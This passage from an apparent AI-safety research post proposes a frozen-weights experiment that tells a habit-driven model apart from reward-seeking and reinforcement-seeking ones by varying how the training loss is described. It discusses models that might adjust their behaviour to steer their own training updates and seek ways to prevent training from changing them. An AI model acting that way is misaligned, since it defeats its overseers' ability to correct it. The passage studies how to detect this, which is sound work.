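The reinforcement-seeker and the creature of habit therefore look the same in every length study so far, because both write longer failed answers under the per-response mean but not under the fixed divisor. Length curves do not rule out the reward-seeker either. It has no reason to pad its answers, but it also has no reason to resist the drift toward longer ones, and the updates change its token probabilities as they do any other model's.

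Habit is by far the best explanation for the published runs. The main runs by Liu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a prompt that describes a user and an assistant but does not mention how training works. A model with no information about the divisor cannot plan around it, and the divisor can lengthen failed answers without any planning, by changing token probabilities. Mallen and Shlegeris expect general motives such as fitness-seeking to have an advantage over narrow habits when a model keeps getting new kinds of training task, but these runs used only one kind of question and one checker.

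Larger models train on far more varied tasks and know more about how developers train them. Mallen writes in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) that current models' misalignment is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

The difference would matter most after training. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen points out that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. A model that writes long failures out of habit would keep doing so, which wastes computing time. A reinforcement-seeker might stop padding once it believed the rule had changed, and might look for other ways to prevent training from changing it.

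### A test with frozen weights

An experiment could separate these models by changing what they are told about training without changing their weights. The experimenters would collect questions that a trained model fails in all of 64 attempts. Before each question, they would add a short description of how the training code will treat the answer, saying that the penalty for a wrong answer is divided by the answer's length, divided by a constant, or multiplied by the answer's length. The descriptions should be equally long and differ in as few words as possible.

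A fourth description would make reward and reinforcement favor different answer lengths. In it, the code divides the loss by response length, and a wrong answer under 300 tokens earns a reward of 0.1 instead of 0. With a baseline of 0.5, a 200-token failure gets a push of −0.4/200 = −0.002 per token, and a 2,000-token failure gets −0.5/2,000 = −0.00025. Training therefore weakens the long answer less, even though the short one earns more reward.

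| Description given to the model | Reward-seeker | Reinforcement-seeker | Creature of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty divided by length | No change | Longer failures | No change |
| Penalty divided by a constant | No change | No change | No change |
| Penalty multiplied by length | No change | Shorter failures | No change |
| Divided by length, 0.1 for a short failure | Shorter failures | Longer failures | No change |

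A real model could lengthen its answers just because the prompt mentions length. The third description controls for this, since a model that reacts only to the topic should change its answer length the same way under it as under the first. A model might also read the description as a hint about what its developers want. To check for this, the experimenters could present the same text as an account of how someone else trains a different model, which would give a reinforcement-seeker no reason to change its answer length.

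If the length of the model's answers didn't change, that would mean little unless the model had understood and believed the description. To check understanding, the experimenters would need to ask it separately which of two wrong answers the update would weaken more, and drop models that answer incorrectly. It is harder to ensure that the model believes the description. Mallen raises the same problem for what he calls "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for misbehaving and see whether it accepts, because the model may reasonably suspect that the offer is false.

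The test takes little compute because it involves no training. If the lengths of a model's failed answers have a standard deviation of half their mean, about 200 failed answers per description would be enough to detect a 10% difference at two standard errors. Running the test on two copies of a model, one trained with the per-response mean and one with a fixed divisor, would also show the drift. If habit is the cause, the first copy should write longer failed answers under every description.

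Mallen and Shlegeris suggest also measuring a pattern's influence by removing it from the network and seeing how much the model's action probabilities change. They offer this as an illustration and caution that such removals may not correspond to anything meaningful. To apply the method to length, researchers would have to find the internal signal that tracks whether the model thinks it is in training, then compare the probability of the end token during failed answers with and without that signal suppressed. Suppressing it should make a reinforcement-seeker stop earlier but should not affect a model acting from habit.
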